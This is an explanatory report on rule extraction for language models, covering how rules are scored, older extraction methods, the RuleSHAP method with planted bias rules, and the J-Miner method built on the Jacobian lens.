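# Logical rules that predict language model behaviour, and tests of whether they are causally relevant

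## What a rule about a language model is and how its fit is scored

Rule extraction is a branch of machine learning research that summarises a trained model's behaviour in short if-then statements, or rules. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, one rule might be "if a message contains the word 'asap', the model marks it urgent". Researchers want such rules because a language model computes its answer from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from looking at those numbers which inputs will lead it to make a mistake or give in to a harmful request. A person can read a rule, compare it with what they know of the task and try it on new inputs.

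A rule can predict a model's answers well even if the factor it names plays no part in producing them. Some researchers therefore change the prompt or the model's internal state and check whether the output changes as the rule implies.

### From text to a yes or a no

This report treats a language model as a function from a prompt to a text answer. Free text is hard to predict with a rule, so researchers first reduce each answer to a behaviour label, a yes-or-no description of what the model did. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) write the label as B(x), which is 1 if the model succeeds on input x under some fixed measure and 0 if it fails. In their main experiments, success means either a correct answer to an arithmetic problem or a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the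 model's safety training). The choice of label limits what a rule can explain. For example, a rule for "answered correctly" cannot explain which wrong answer the model gave. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different labels on different runs unless the experimenter switches the randomness off.

A predicate is a readable yes-or-no property, such as "the message contains 'asap'" or "the first operand is divisible by 3". A rule combines predicates with AND, OR and NOT to predict the behaviour label. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard layout, disjunctive normal form, which joins predicates with AND to make clauses and joins clauses with OR to make the rule. For example, "(Contains 'asap' AND NOT contains 'no rush') OR mentions a deadline today" has two clauses. A rule of any length is a function r(x) that returns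 yes or no for each input, so one can count how often it agrees with B(x).

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a rule set or a decision tree, fitted to imitate the outputs of a complicated one. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each path from the first question to a final answer is an AND of conditions, so a tree can be rewritten as a set of rules. A surrogate for a language model is trained on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, so a good surrogate also reproduces the model's systematic errors.

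A rule can be global, meaning that it should hold across a whole task, or local, meaning that it accounts for one output and perhaps for nearby inputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) rates local rules as more faithful, which makes sense, since each has to hold for fewer inputs. However, one needs a great many local rules to say anything about the whole task.

Methods also differ in how much access the researcher has to the model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish white-box access, where the researcher can inspect the whole model, from black-box access, where the researcher can only send queries and read the replies. Outsiders who study a commercial model through its public interface have only black-box access.

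### Rule extraction before language models

Extracting rules from neural networks is a much older practice than chatbots. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* and dated the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, but interest then declined until people began to worry about how to interpret deep networks.

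*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) supplied the vocabulary that later surveys kept. Its taxonomy compares methods on five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internals, whether it carries over to other networks, the quality of the rules and how much computation it needs. Most later surveys sort papers by the second dimension. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its inputs and outputs. A decompositional method writes a rule for every internal unit, then merges these into rules that link inputs to outputs. An eclectic method examines the internals but extracts rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

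In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN, a pedagogical extractor described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree learners run short of data because each question splits the examples, leaving only a few for choosing the questions near the bottom. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and has the network classify them, so that each question is chosen using at least 1,000 cases. It extends the tree where the potential gain is largest, measured as the share of inputs that reach a node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

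On a heart-disease data set of 303 cases with 13 features each, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data classified 71.0% correctly. The TREPAN tree was right on 81.8% (its accuracy) and agreed with the network on 94.1% (its fidelity). Either score can be higher. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree's accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity only 85.7%, so it must have been right where the network was wrong on at least 1.9% of the sequences. Such disagreements are welcome in a classifier but count as errors in a surrogate, which is meant to reproduce the network's output.

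Work on text began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a running state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, summarised such networks as finite automata, which move between states as they read each symbol and then accept or reject the string. Their algorithm learns the automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, returns a string on which they differ. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a real network, so Weiss and colleagues compared the automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states and ran the network itself on any string where the two disagreed.

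For networks trained on small artificial languages, the extracted automata generally agreed with the network on more than 99% of strings. Extraction failed for one network, which was trained to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search quickly found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds there was still no usable automaton, and a candidate with 134 states did little better than chance. The network's perfect test score showed very little about how it would treat strings unlike those in the sample, and a rule's score on a fixed set of prompts calls for the same caution.

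*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains individual predictions instead of describing the whole model. An anchor is a local rule that is sufficient for one prediction. For example, a sentiment model calls the review "This movie is not bad" positive. The method keeps some of the words, replaces the others with similar ones at random and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If it does in at least 95% of the variants that keep "not" and "bad", those two words are an anchor. Among the rules that meet this threshold, the method searches for the one that applies most widely. On three tabular data sets, the anchors matched the model in 93% to nearly 100% of the cases where they applied, but a single anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases on average.

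In a trial that illustrates this trade-off, 26 students were asked to predict whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000, and could decline to answer. With no explanation, they made predictions for 80% of the people, and 55% of those predictions were correct. After seeing one anchor, they made predictions for 43% of the people, and all were correct. After seeing a second, they made predictions for 62%, and 87% of those were correct.

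Most of the older methods could not handle text. TREPAN worked on tables of 13 to 64 features. A prompt has no columns, and giving every possible word its own column makes the number of candidate rules explode. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that almost no readable rule-based system suits text for this reason. TREPAN also generates its queries by drawing each feature separately, and words drawn separately do not make sentences. Automata extraction relied on alphabets of at most a few dozen characters and on fairly simple behaviour. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that decompositional methods assume each internal unit acts like an on-off switch with its own meaning, whereas networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Most of these methods also date from networks with no more than three hidden layers.

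The usual solution is to replace raw words with a list of predicates that people write or another language model proposes. This makes the problem manageable, but the result depends heavily on the list, because the rule learner cannot find a rule that uses a predicate missing from it.

### Scoring a rule

Suppose a language model sorts 1,000 messages and marks 200 of them "urgent". Someone proposes the rule "contains 'asap'", which matches 180 messages, 150 of which the model marked urgent. All the usual scores come from four counts.

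| | Model: urgent | Model: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Rule does not fire | 50 | 770 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

It helps to compare the rule with a lazy rival that never fires and so always guesses "not urgent".

| Score | Meaning | "asap" rule | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | share of all messages on which rule and model agree | (150 + 770) / 1,000 = 92% | 80% |
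| Coverage | share of all messages on which the rule fires | 180 / 1,000 = 18% | 0% |
| Precision | of the messages where the rule fires, the share the model marked urgent | 150 / 180 = 83% | undefined |
| Recall | of the messages the model marked urgent, the share where the rule fires | 150 / 200 = 75% | 0% |
| MCC | correlation between rule and model | about 0.74 | 0 by convention |

Accuracy can't be calculated here because the example doesn't include which messages really were urgent. If the model marks a newsletter urgent because it contains "asap", that message raises the rule's fidelity but lowers its accuracy. Fidelity is the relevant measure for explaining the model.

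Fidelity can be high even when a rule is poor. In the right-hand column, a rule with no content reaches 80%, so the 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. If the model marked only 50 messages urgent, a rule that caught 10 of them with no false alarms would have a fidelity of 96%, even though it missed the other 40.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that does not reward this. Write TP for the cases where rule and model both answer yes (150 here), TN for those where both answer no (770), FP for those where only the rule answers yes (30) and FN for those where only the model does (50). Then

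MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the "asap" rule, the numerator is 150 × 770 − 30 × 50 = 114,000. The denominator is the square root of 180 × 200 × 800 × 820, or about 153,700, so the score is 0.74. Scores range from −1, where the rule and model always disagree, to 1, where they always agree, and a coin toss scores 0 on average. The rule that caught 10 of 50 urgent messages scores 0.44, which is a much fairer measure of its fit than its 96% accuracy. The formula gives zero divided by zero for a rule that never fires, and Chicco and Jurman show by a limiting argument that 0 is the sensible value.

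Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.79 for the "asap" rule. F1 ignores the 770 messages that the rule and the model both label "not urgent". It also depends on which label counts as positive. If "not urgent" is the positive label, the same rule's F1 rises to 0.95, while its MCC stays at 0.74.

No principle determines how high an MCC must be for a rule to count as a good fit. Sovrano and colleagues separately count the rules that reach 0.70 on held-out cases, meaning inputs not used to learn the rule, and the "asap" rule would just pass. A rule's score also depends on how the experimenter chose the inputs. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, score their rules on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a common and reasonable design. Balancing the messages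 in the same way, by keeping all 200 urgent ones but only 200 of the others, would reduce the "asap" rule's false positives from 30 to 7 or 8 and raise its precision from 83% to about 95%, without any change to the rule or the model.

Length also matters, because people have to read the rules. Longer rule sets often fit better, but not always. On a small benchmark called MAGIC, Geng and colleagues compared an older extractor, which needed about 392 clauses to reach 87.4% fidelity, with their own, which reached 90.8% with six clauses.

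### Inside a transformer

Fidelity and MCC need only inputs and outputs, but some rules use predicates about the model's internal state and some tests change that state, so it helps to know how a model works inside. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, often called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

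A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a prompt. Its weights are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Researchers often call a single activation a neuron, but the term's meaning varies. Sovrano and colleagues use it for one entry in the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, and they point out that choosing another component would give different neurons. A predicate can be a condition on a neuron, such as "neuron 212 is above 0.5", but it may have no readable meaning because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

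Attention determines how much each position draws on earlier positions and on itself. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At position t, a head gives each position i up to and including t a score. It multiplies the current vector x(t) by a query matrix Q and the vector x(i) by a key matrix K, then takes the dot product: s(t, i) = Qx(t) · Kx(i). It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights a(t, i) that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of a(t, i)Vx(i) over all these positions, where V is a third matrix that determines what information gets copied.

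A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations to break them into more readable parts. It writes an activation vector x as f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … plus an error. Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f(x) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once, so only a few are active on any one input. Some features are easy to interpret. For example, Friedman and colleagues show one in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that becomes active at the word "then" when "If" came earlier in the passage. Whether a feature is active is a yes-or-no property, so it can serve as a predicate. But a person or a language model usually names the feature by looking at passages that activate it, and Friedman and colleagues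 warn that such names are subjective and often incomplete.

### Predicting an output and producing it

If the "asap" rule does just as well on the next thousand messages, it has predictive relevance, which means that knowing whether its condition holds helps to guess what the model will do. The scores in the table measure only this. Perhaps the model reacts to job titles in the signature, and managers often write "asap". The rule would then fit exactly as well, even though the word has no effect on the model.

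Vidal and Ferry describe a general version of this problem, the Rashomon effect, in which many models can reach nearly the same accuracy on a task while relying on different features. Surrogates are models too, so the effect should apply to them as well. The rules "contains 'asap'" and "comes from a manager" might each agree with the language model on 92% of messages, and a higher MCC for one would not show which feature the model responds to.

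We can therefore ask of any rule whether it predicts the output and whether its condition causes the output. A condition is causally relevant, roughly, if changing whether it holds, with everything else fixed, changes what the model does. Recorded answers are enough to test prediction, but testing causal relevance requires changing the condition, for example by deleting "asap" from the message, and running the model again.

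## Learning rules from prompts and answers alone

With only black-box access to a language model, a researcher has to turn prompts and answers into a table before a rule learner can use them. RuleSHAP fills the table with scores for broad properties, such as how controversial a topic is. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, introduced the method and revised the paper in 2026. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, and the "injected" biases are planted rules, which the experimenter builds into a model's behaviour to see whether a method finds them.)

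### Scoring topics and answers

Sovrano looked for systematic slants in how language models explain topics connected with the United Nations' goals on climate, health and gender equality. Each prompt asks for an explanation of one topic, and the language models supplied the topics. After Sovrano removed near-duplicates, each model had between 4,180 topics (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 (the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models).

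The audited model also scores every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties: how common it is, how positive, negative and neutral, how conceptually dense, technically complicated, socially controversial, unambiguous and interdisciplinary, and how much it varies between regions and over time. The scores are meant to describe how texts across the web treat the topic. Using the audited model as the judge makes sense if its picture of a topic shapes its explanation, because then its own scores are the relevant ones even where they are wrong about the web. The scores seem fairly stable. When Sovrano reworded the scoring prompts for 80 topics, 87.5% of scores agreed exactly and 99.8% agreed to within a point.

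Seven numbers describe each answer. Ordinary software computes four: length in characters, sentiment, subjectivity and the Gunning fog index, which is higher for text that is harder to read. The language model rates the other three, again from 1 to 5: how much the explanation overloads the reader, oversimplifies the topic or frames it in a slanted way. Because these are numbers rather than yes-or-no behaviour labels, a RuleSHAP rule predicts that a score will be higher or lower when the rule's condition holds.

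The rule learner receives only numerical scores, not the text itself. If a model wrote longer answers about topics that mention a country by name, RuleSHAP could at best find some property that tends to go with country names. The scores may also fail to measure what their names suggest. GPT-4o's explanation of "pathological mechanisms in neurovascular coupling" got a subjectivity score of 0.593, while its explanation of charity shop purchases scored close to 0. The first text is dry medical prose, but it contains words such as "adequate", "key" and "crucial", which the scoring software apparently treats as signs of opinion. A rule that predicts the subjectivity score may therefore partly predict the use of such adjectives.

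### Which properties matter: Shapley values

RuleSHAP first estimates how much each property matters, using an idea from game theory. A Shapley value is one player's fair share of what a group of players earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a popular tool for explaining models, called SHAP, in which the players are the model's inputs and the earnings are its output. For property i out of n, the Shapley value is

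φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of properties that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of properties in S. The term v(S) is the output when the properties in S have their actual values and all others have a background value. The right-hand bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change from adding i over all orderings.

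Shapley values can identify which properties affect a model's output, but they can't distinguish an AND from a sum, so they are no substitute for a rule. Suppose a model writes 1,300 characters about topics that are both controversial and technical, and 300 about everything else. For a topic that is both, adding controversy first changes nothing, and adding it after technicality adds 1,000 characters, so its Shapley value is the average, 500. Technicality also gets 500. If a second model adds 500 characters for each property, whether or not the other is present, both Shapley values are again 500.

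Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values divide credit additively among a model's inputs while meeting three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's prediction, missing inputs must get nothing, and an input's share must never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

These values describe one topic at a time. To get a single weight for each property, Sovrano takes the average size of its Shapley value over all topics, adds the standard deviation of those sizes and divides by the total for all 11 properties, so that the weights sum to 1. Adding the standard deviation gives more weight to properties that rarely have an effect but have a large one when they do. For example, a property that adds 1,000 characters to 5% of answers has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 218, so it scores 268 before the final division, while a property that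 adds 100 characters to every answer scores 100. Of the ranking methods Sovrano tried, this one was best at identifying the properties in the planted rules.

### From trees to rules

The rest of RuleSHAP modifies RuleFit, an older algorithm that *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced for tabular data. Both algorithms generate many candidate rules and then discard most of them.

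The candidate rules come from boosted decision trees. Boosting grows many small trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Every branching point and endpoint below the top of a tree gives a candidate rule. Friedman and Popescu count eight such rules in a tree with five endpoints, and they extracted 5,000 rules from 500 trees with six endpoints each.

RuleSHAP changes how XGBoost, the program that grows the trees, selects their questions. XGBoost can sample a few columns of the table at each level of a tree, and the user can set each column's chance of selection. Sovrano sets these chances according to the Shapley weights and has XGBoost sample about one column, or property, per level, then try every possible threshold for it. Suppose that only two of the 11 properties matter and that a path has three questions. With equal chances, 45% of paths would include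 at least one of the two. If the Shapley weights gave the pair a combined chance of one half at each level, 87.5% would. Weights that favoured the wrong properties would reduce the share below 45%.

A plain decision tree can serve as the surrogate on its own, without these extra steps. However, each of its rules includes every condition on the path from the root, even those irrelevant to the behaviour.

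### Pruning with LASSO

To prune the candidates, RuleFit uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It chooses the coefficients w that minimise

½ Σₖ (vₖ − Σⱼ Xₖⱼ wⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here k indexes the topics and j the candidate rules. vₖ is the recorded score of the answer on topic k, such as its length. Xₖⱼ is 1 if the condition of rule j holds for topic k and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient wⱼ is the amount that rule j adds to the predicted score when its condition holds. The first term measures the prediction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the size of each coefficient, at a rate α that the user sets. A rule gets a coefficient of zero and drops out if including it would reduce the error by less than it increases the penalty. According to Friedman and Popescu, this typically removes 80% to 90% of the candidates.

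RuleSHAP keeps the first term and changes the charge:

½ Σₖ (vₖ − Σⱼ Xₖⱼ wⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / ρⱼ

The new quantity ρⱼ is the average Shapley weight of the properties in rule j, so rules about important properties receive a smaller penalty. Suppose commonality has a weight of 0.30, positivity 0.26 and interdisciplinarity 0.04. A rule about the first two has a ρ of 0.28 and a penalty of about 3.6α per unit of coefficient. Adding a condition on interdisciplinarity lowers ρ to 0.20 and raises the penalty to 5α. If the two rules apply to nearly the same topics, the shorter one will usually be kept.

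Unequal penalties have some theoretical support. Zou showed in *The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties* (2006) that plain LASSO can sometimes select the wrong variables even with unlimited data, and that suitable weights on the penalty fix this. Sovrano's formula has the same form, but Zou's guarantee applies only if the Shapley weights indicate reasonably well which rules matter, which is hard to know in advance.

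Finally, the algorithm ranks the surviving rules. RuleFit multiplies the size of a rule's coefficient by √(c(1 − c)), where c is the rule's coverage. The factor is 0.5 for a rule that fires on half of all topics and about 0.22 for one that fires on 5%. RuleSHAP ranks by the coefficient's size alone, because a slant that affects few topics may still be worth finding.

### Looking for planted rules

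Nobody knows the true rules behind a language model's ordinary answers, so Sovrano added known ones. A short program checks each topic's scores and, if they meet a condition, sends the model an extra instruction with the prompt. Sovrano did this with five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in two sizes) at three levels of complexity.

In the simplest setting, topics with a commonality of 4 or less get one-sentence explanations and the rest get several paragraphs. The second setting is conjunctive, meaning that it joins conditions with AND. The model writes several paragraphs if commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, and it is also told to sound sceptical and frustrated if positivity is at least 4. The third setting keeps these rules and adds an instruction to use convoluted language for topics whose interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5. Sovrano calls this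 setting non-convex because there are gaps between those scores, so no single threshold captures them. Each instruction affects several of the seven output scores, which gives three pairs of trigger and affected output in the first setting, five in the second and six in the third.

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, in which a method scores 1 if the planted rule is first on its list, ½ if it is second, and so on. The version "at 1" counts only first place, so it is the share of pairs for which the top rule is exactly the planted one. The table gives the number of such pairs across the five models, with the share in brackets.

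| Setting | Pairs | RuleSHAP | RuleFit | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 15 | 10 (0.67) | 6 (0.40) | 0 |
| Conjunctive | 25 | 18 (0.72) | 8 (0.32) | 0 |
| Non-convex | 30 | 12 (0.40) | 8 (0.27) | 0 |
| All | 70 | 40 (0.571) | 22 (0.314) | 0 |

RuleSHAP's advantage is largest for conjunctions. The gaps alone don't fully explain the drop in the third setting. Five of that setting's six pairs also appear in the conjunctive setting, so if RuleSHAP had found those at the same rate as before and missed every new one, it would still have scored 0.60. Perhaps the instruction to write convolutedly also changes the length and tone of the answers, which makes the other rules harder to detect.

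Decision trees failed even with a single condition. Sovrano attributes this to overfitting, but the inherited questions must also lower their score when only an exact match counts.

Most of RuleSHAP's gain comes from the weighted sampling of properties. Without it, RuleSHAP finds 13 of the 70 rules, fewer than plain RuleFit. With weighted sampling and ordinary LASSO it finds 33, and with weighted sampling and weighted LASSO it finds 40.

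RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit also depends on the kind of output. On the 30 pairs whose output is length, subjectivity or readability, RuleSHAP finds 22 planted rules and RuleFit finds 17. On the 40 pairs where the language model rates its own answers, RuleSHAP finds 18 and RuleFit finds 5. Most of the overall difference therefore comes from the self-rated outputs, which Sovrano treats as supplementary because the model rates answers it wrote.

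The planted conditions use the same 11 scores that the rule learner receives, which makes the test easier because the right predicates are always available. The program checks whether a condition holds, so the language model only has to follow an instruction, but it does not always do so closely. In the simplest setting, the distance correlation between commonality and answer length (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for the smaller Llama. When a rule has so little effect on the answers, missing it is weak evidence of a fault in the learner.

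Even successful runs produce too many rules to check by hand, so in practice an auditor depends on how the rules are ranked. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, RuleFit between 1,096 and 2,489, and decision trees between 648 and 1,058.

### The same fit from the wrong rule

An exact match is a strict standard, so Sovrano also used the MCC to score how well the rules fit, regardless of wording. The top-ranked rules score almost the same, 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, although RuleSHAP's top rule is the planted one nearly twice as often.

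This is possible because most of the misses concern the right output or get the direction of the effect right, but have a wrong threshold or predicate. Suppose the planted condition, "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3", holds for 300 of 1,000 topics, and another 60 topics have commonality at most 2 but positivity below 3. The rule "commonality at most 2" holds for all 360. Its MCC against the planted condition is 0.87, even though it omits half of the condition. An auditor who believed it would expect long answers about every uncommon topic and would be wrong about the 60 less positive ones.

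RuleSHAP's lists contain many near misses even when it succeeds. For GPT-4o in the non-convex setting, the planted rule for answer length ranks first, and the same rule with an extra condition, that interdisciplinarity is at least 3, ranks third. The planted rule doesn't involve interdisciplinarity, but only someone who had planted it would know to ignore that condition.

Fit alone can't identify the correct rule, as the Rashomon effect would suggest. In this benchmark, a difference of only 0.01 in MCC accompanied a difference of 26 percentage points in how often the top rule was correct. An auditor of a real model can measure only the fit, because there is no planted rule to compare with.

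### Answers borrowed from other topics

RuleSHAP calculates Shapley values from stored answers without querying the language model again, although the Shapley formula appears to describe an experiment in which one changes a property and observes the output. To calculate v(S), RuleSHAP needs the output for a topic with some scores at their actual values and the others at the background value, which is the lowest in the data. But a language model can't take 11 scores as a prompt, and there may be no topic that is just like vaccination except for being less positive. RuleSHAP therefore searches the recorded topics for the one whose scores are closest to the required ones, picks at random if several tie, and uses the stored answer for that topic.

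Sovrano checked how much the random choice among tied topics matters. About 23% of 24,576 lookups produced a tie, and the chosen topic's subjectivity differed from the average of the tied topics by only 0.012 to 0.030, so ties seem to matter little. A bigger concern is that the borrowed answer may differ from what the model would have written if only the one property had changed, and Sovrano gives no bound on this error. For example, the closest match for a less positive "vaccination" might be "vaccine injuries", which differs in much more than positivity.

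Statisticians have argued about a similar choice in Shapley calculations. When an input is left out, it can be replaced with values that usually accompany the remaining inputs (the observational approach) or with values drawn without regard to them (the interventional approach). In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat this as a causal question and favour the interventional approach, because it breaks the link between the omitted input and the inputs it usually occurs with.

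Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how observational Shapley values can go wrong. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Observational values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with inputs the model does use, while interventional values gave it none. In a second example, they reset loan applicants' details to average values, starting with the details with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They prefer observational values for some purposes, such as finding which genes affect a drug response, where the model is only a means of studying the world, but an audit of a language model studies the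 model itself.

RuleSHAP falls between the two. Resetting scores to a background value is interventional in form, but the answer comes from a real topic, which also has the other features that usually accompany its scores. The trees and the LASSO are then fitted to the same recorded answers. Friedman and Popescu gave a similar warning about RuleFit, that a variable with no influence on the outcome can still look useful if it correlates with an important one missing from the model. RuleSHAP's 11 properties leave out much of the text they represent. The learning step is therefore observational, and its rules have at most predictive relevance until someone tests them.

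### Ordinary answers and steering

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models' ordinary answers, with no planted rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama all wrote more readable explanations of common topics, and GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama also wrote less readable ones of controversial topics. To test whether such patterns hold across topics, Sovrano learned rules for the smaller Llama on five random subsets of topics and applied them to the rest. On average, 97% of the effects kept their direction, so the patterns are stable, but they may still be correlations rather than causes.

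Sovrano next used the rules to decide where to intervene. One rule predicts more subjective answers for topics that are dense, uncommon, very negative and not very neutral. Sovrano told the model to write in a strictly objective tone for only the 173 topics that match this rule, and average subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. With a second rule, which applies to 55 topics, it fell from 0.56 to 0.07. For topics that match two rules predicting hard-to-read answers, an instruction to write simply lowered the fog index from between 19 and 20 to below 15. Some of these instructions also changed other aspects of style, such as length.

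This is a sensible use of rules, since an operator can correct only the answers that need it. But the experiment is weak evidence about causes, because it changes the instruction but not the topic's density, rarity or negativity. Telling a model to be objective would presumably make its answers less subjective on many other topics too.

Sovrano accepts this limit and calls the extracted rules "audit hypotheses" that still need targeted tests. In their work on neurons, Sovrano and colleagues use RuleSHAP only to propose rules, then test those rules by changing the model's internal activations.

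## Learning rules over a model's internal features

RuleSHAP's predicates describe the topic of a prompt, so its rules cannot include conditions on the language model's internal activations. Researchers with access to those activations can build predicates from them instead, hoping the rules will better reflect how the model reaches its answer. The main difficulty is interpreting these rules, because a condition on a single neuron often has no clear meaning.

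In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary words and build rules from those words. They study classifiers, here small language models trained further (fine-tuned) to answer one question about a text. Most of their experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it separately for six yes-or-no tasks: spotting spam in text messages, judging the sentiment of tweets and of film reviews, and detecting formality, toxicity and sarcasm. The classifier's answer is the behaviour label.

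### Translating activations into words

The translation tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix U to score every token in the vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this step to vectors from earlier layers. This works only if the earlier layers represent a concept in the same direction as the final layer, and the output is often gibberish.

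The Jacobian lens converts the earlier vector first. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry here is the amount by which one number in the final vector changes per unit of a very small change in one number of the earlier vector. The rates differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

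h_ℓ(t) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. The lens scores tokens for a vector h by computing U · norm(J(ℓ)h), where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The top-scoring tokens are the ones that h would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. If J(ℓ) leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

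The same paper describes a third tool, the tuned lens, which learns a conversion for each layer by matching the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues object that this method captures correlation rather than causation. On prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's choice of words in general text. This is a causal effect, but not the one needed to explain a classifier. Gao and colleagues calculated their averages from 1,000 Wikipedia passages, so a reading of "bad" doesn't show that the classifier's verdict on a particular tweet depends on that activation. The estimate is also a linear approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the best linear approximation for small changes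 and analyses its bias for larger ones.

The basic lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the informative range in one Claude model at about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Gao and colleagues start at layer 14 in a model with layers 0 to 23, which is 58% of the way through.

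### From words to a rule

J-Miner runs each message through the classifier and applies the lens at every token of the message and every layer from 14 up. It keeps the three top-scoring words at each position and layer and pools them into one list per message. Each word v gives a predicate, c(v), which is 1 if v is on the list and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues remove the label names so that a rule can't predict spam from the word "spam".

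They next rank the words by how differently they occur under the two verdicts:

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

Here π₁(v) is the share of messages with verdict 1 that have v on their list, and π₀(v) is the same share for verdict 0. Suppose "click" is on the list for 60% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 5% of the rest, so its gap Δ is 0.55. A rule that predicts spam whenever "click" is present is right for 60% of the messages called spam and 95% of the rest, an average of 77.5%. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule using only that word can have a higher average than ½ + Δ/2, which is 77.5% in this example.

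J-Miner drops words that occur in fewer than 3% of messages and keeps the top K of the rest, usually 16. It then fits two kinds of surrogate to the classifier's verdicts. One is a Boolean formula that joins at most five of the predicates, or their negations, with AND and OR. J-Miner searches the possible formulas for the one with the highest fidelity. The other is a scorecard,

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

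which predicts verdict 1 if z is above zero. The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting yes-or-no outcomes. A scorecard over yes-or-no predicates is equivalent to some Boolean formula, though often a very long one.

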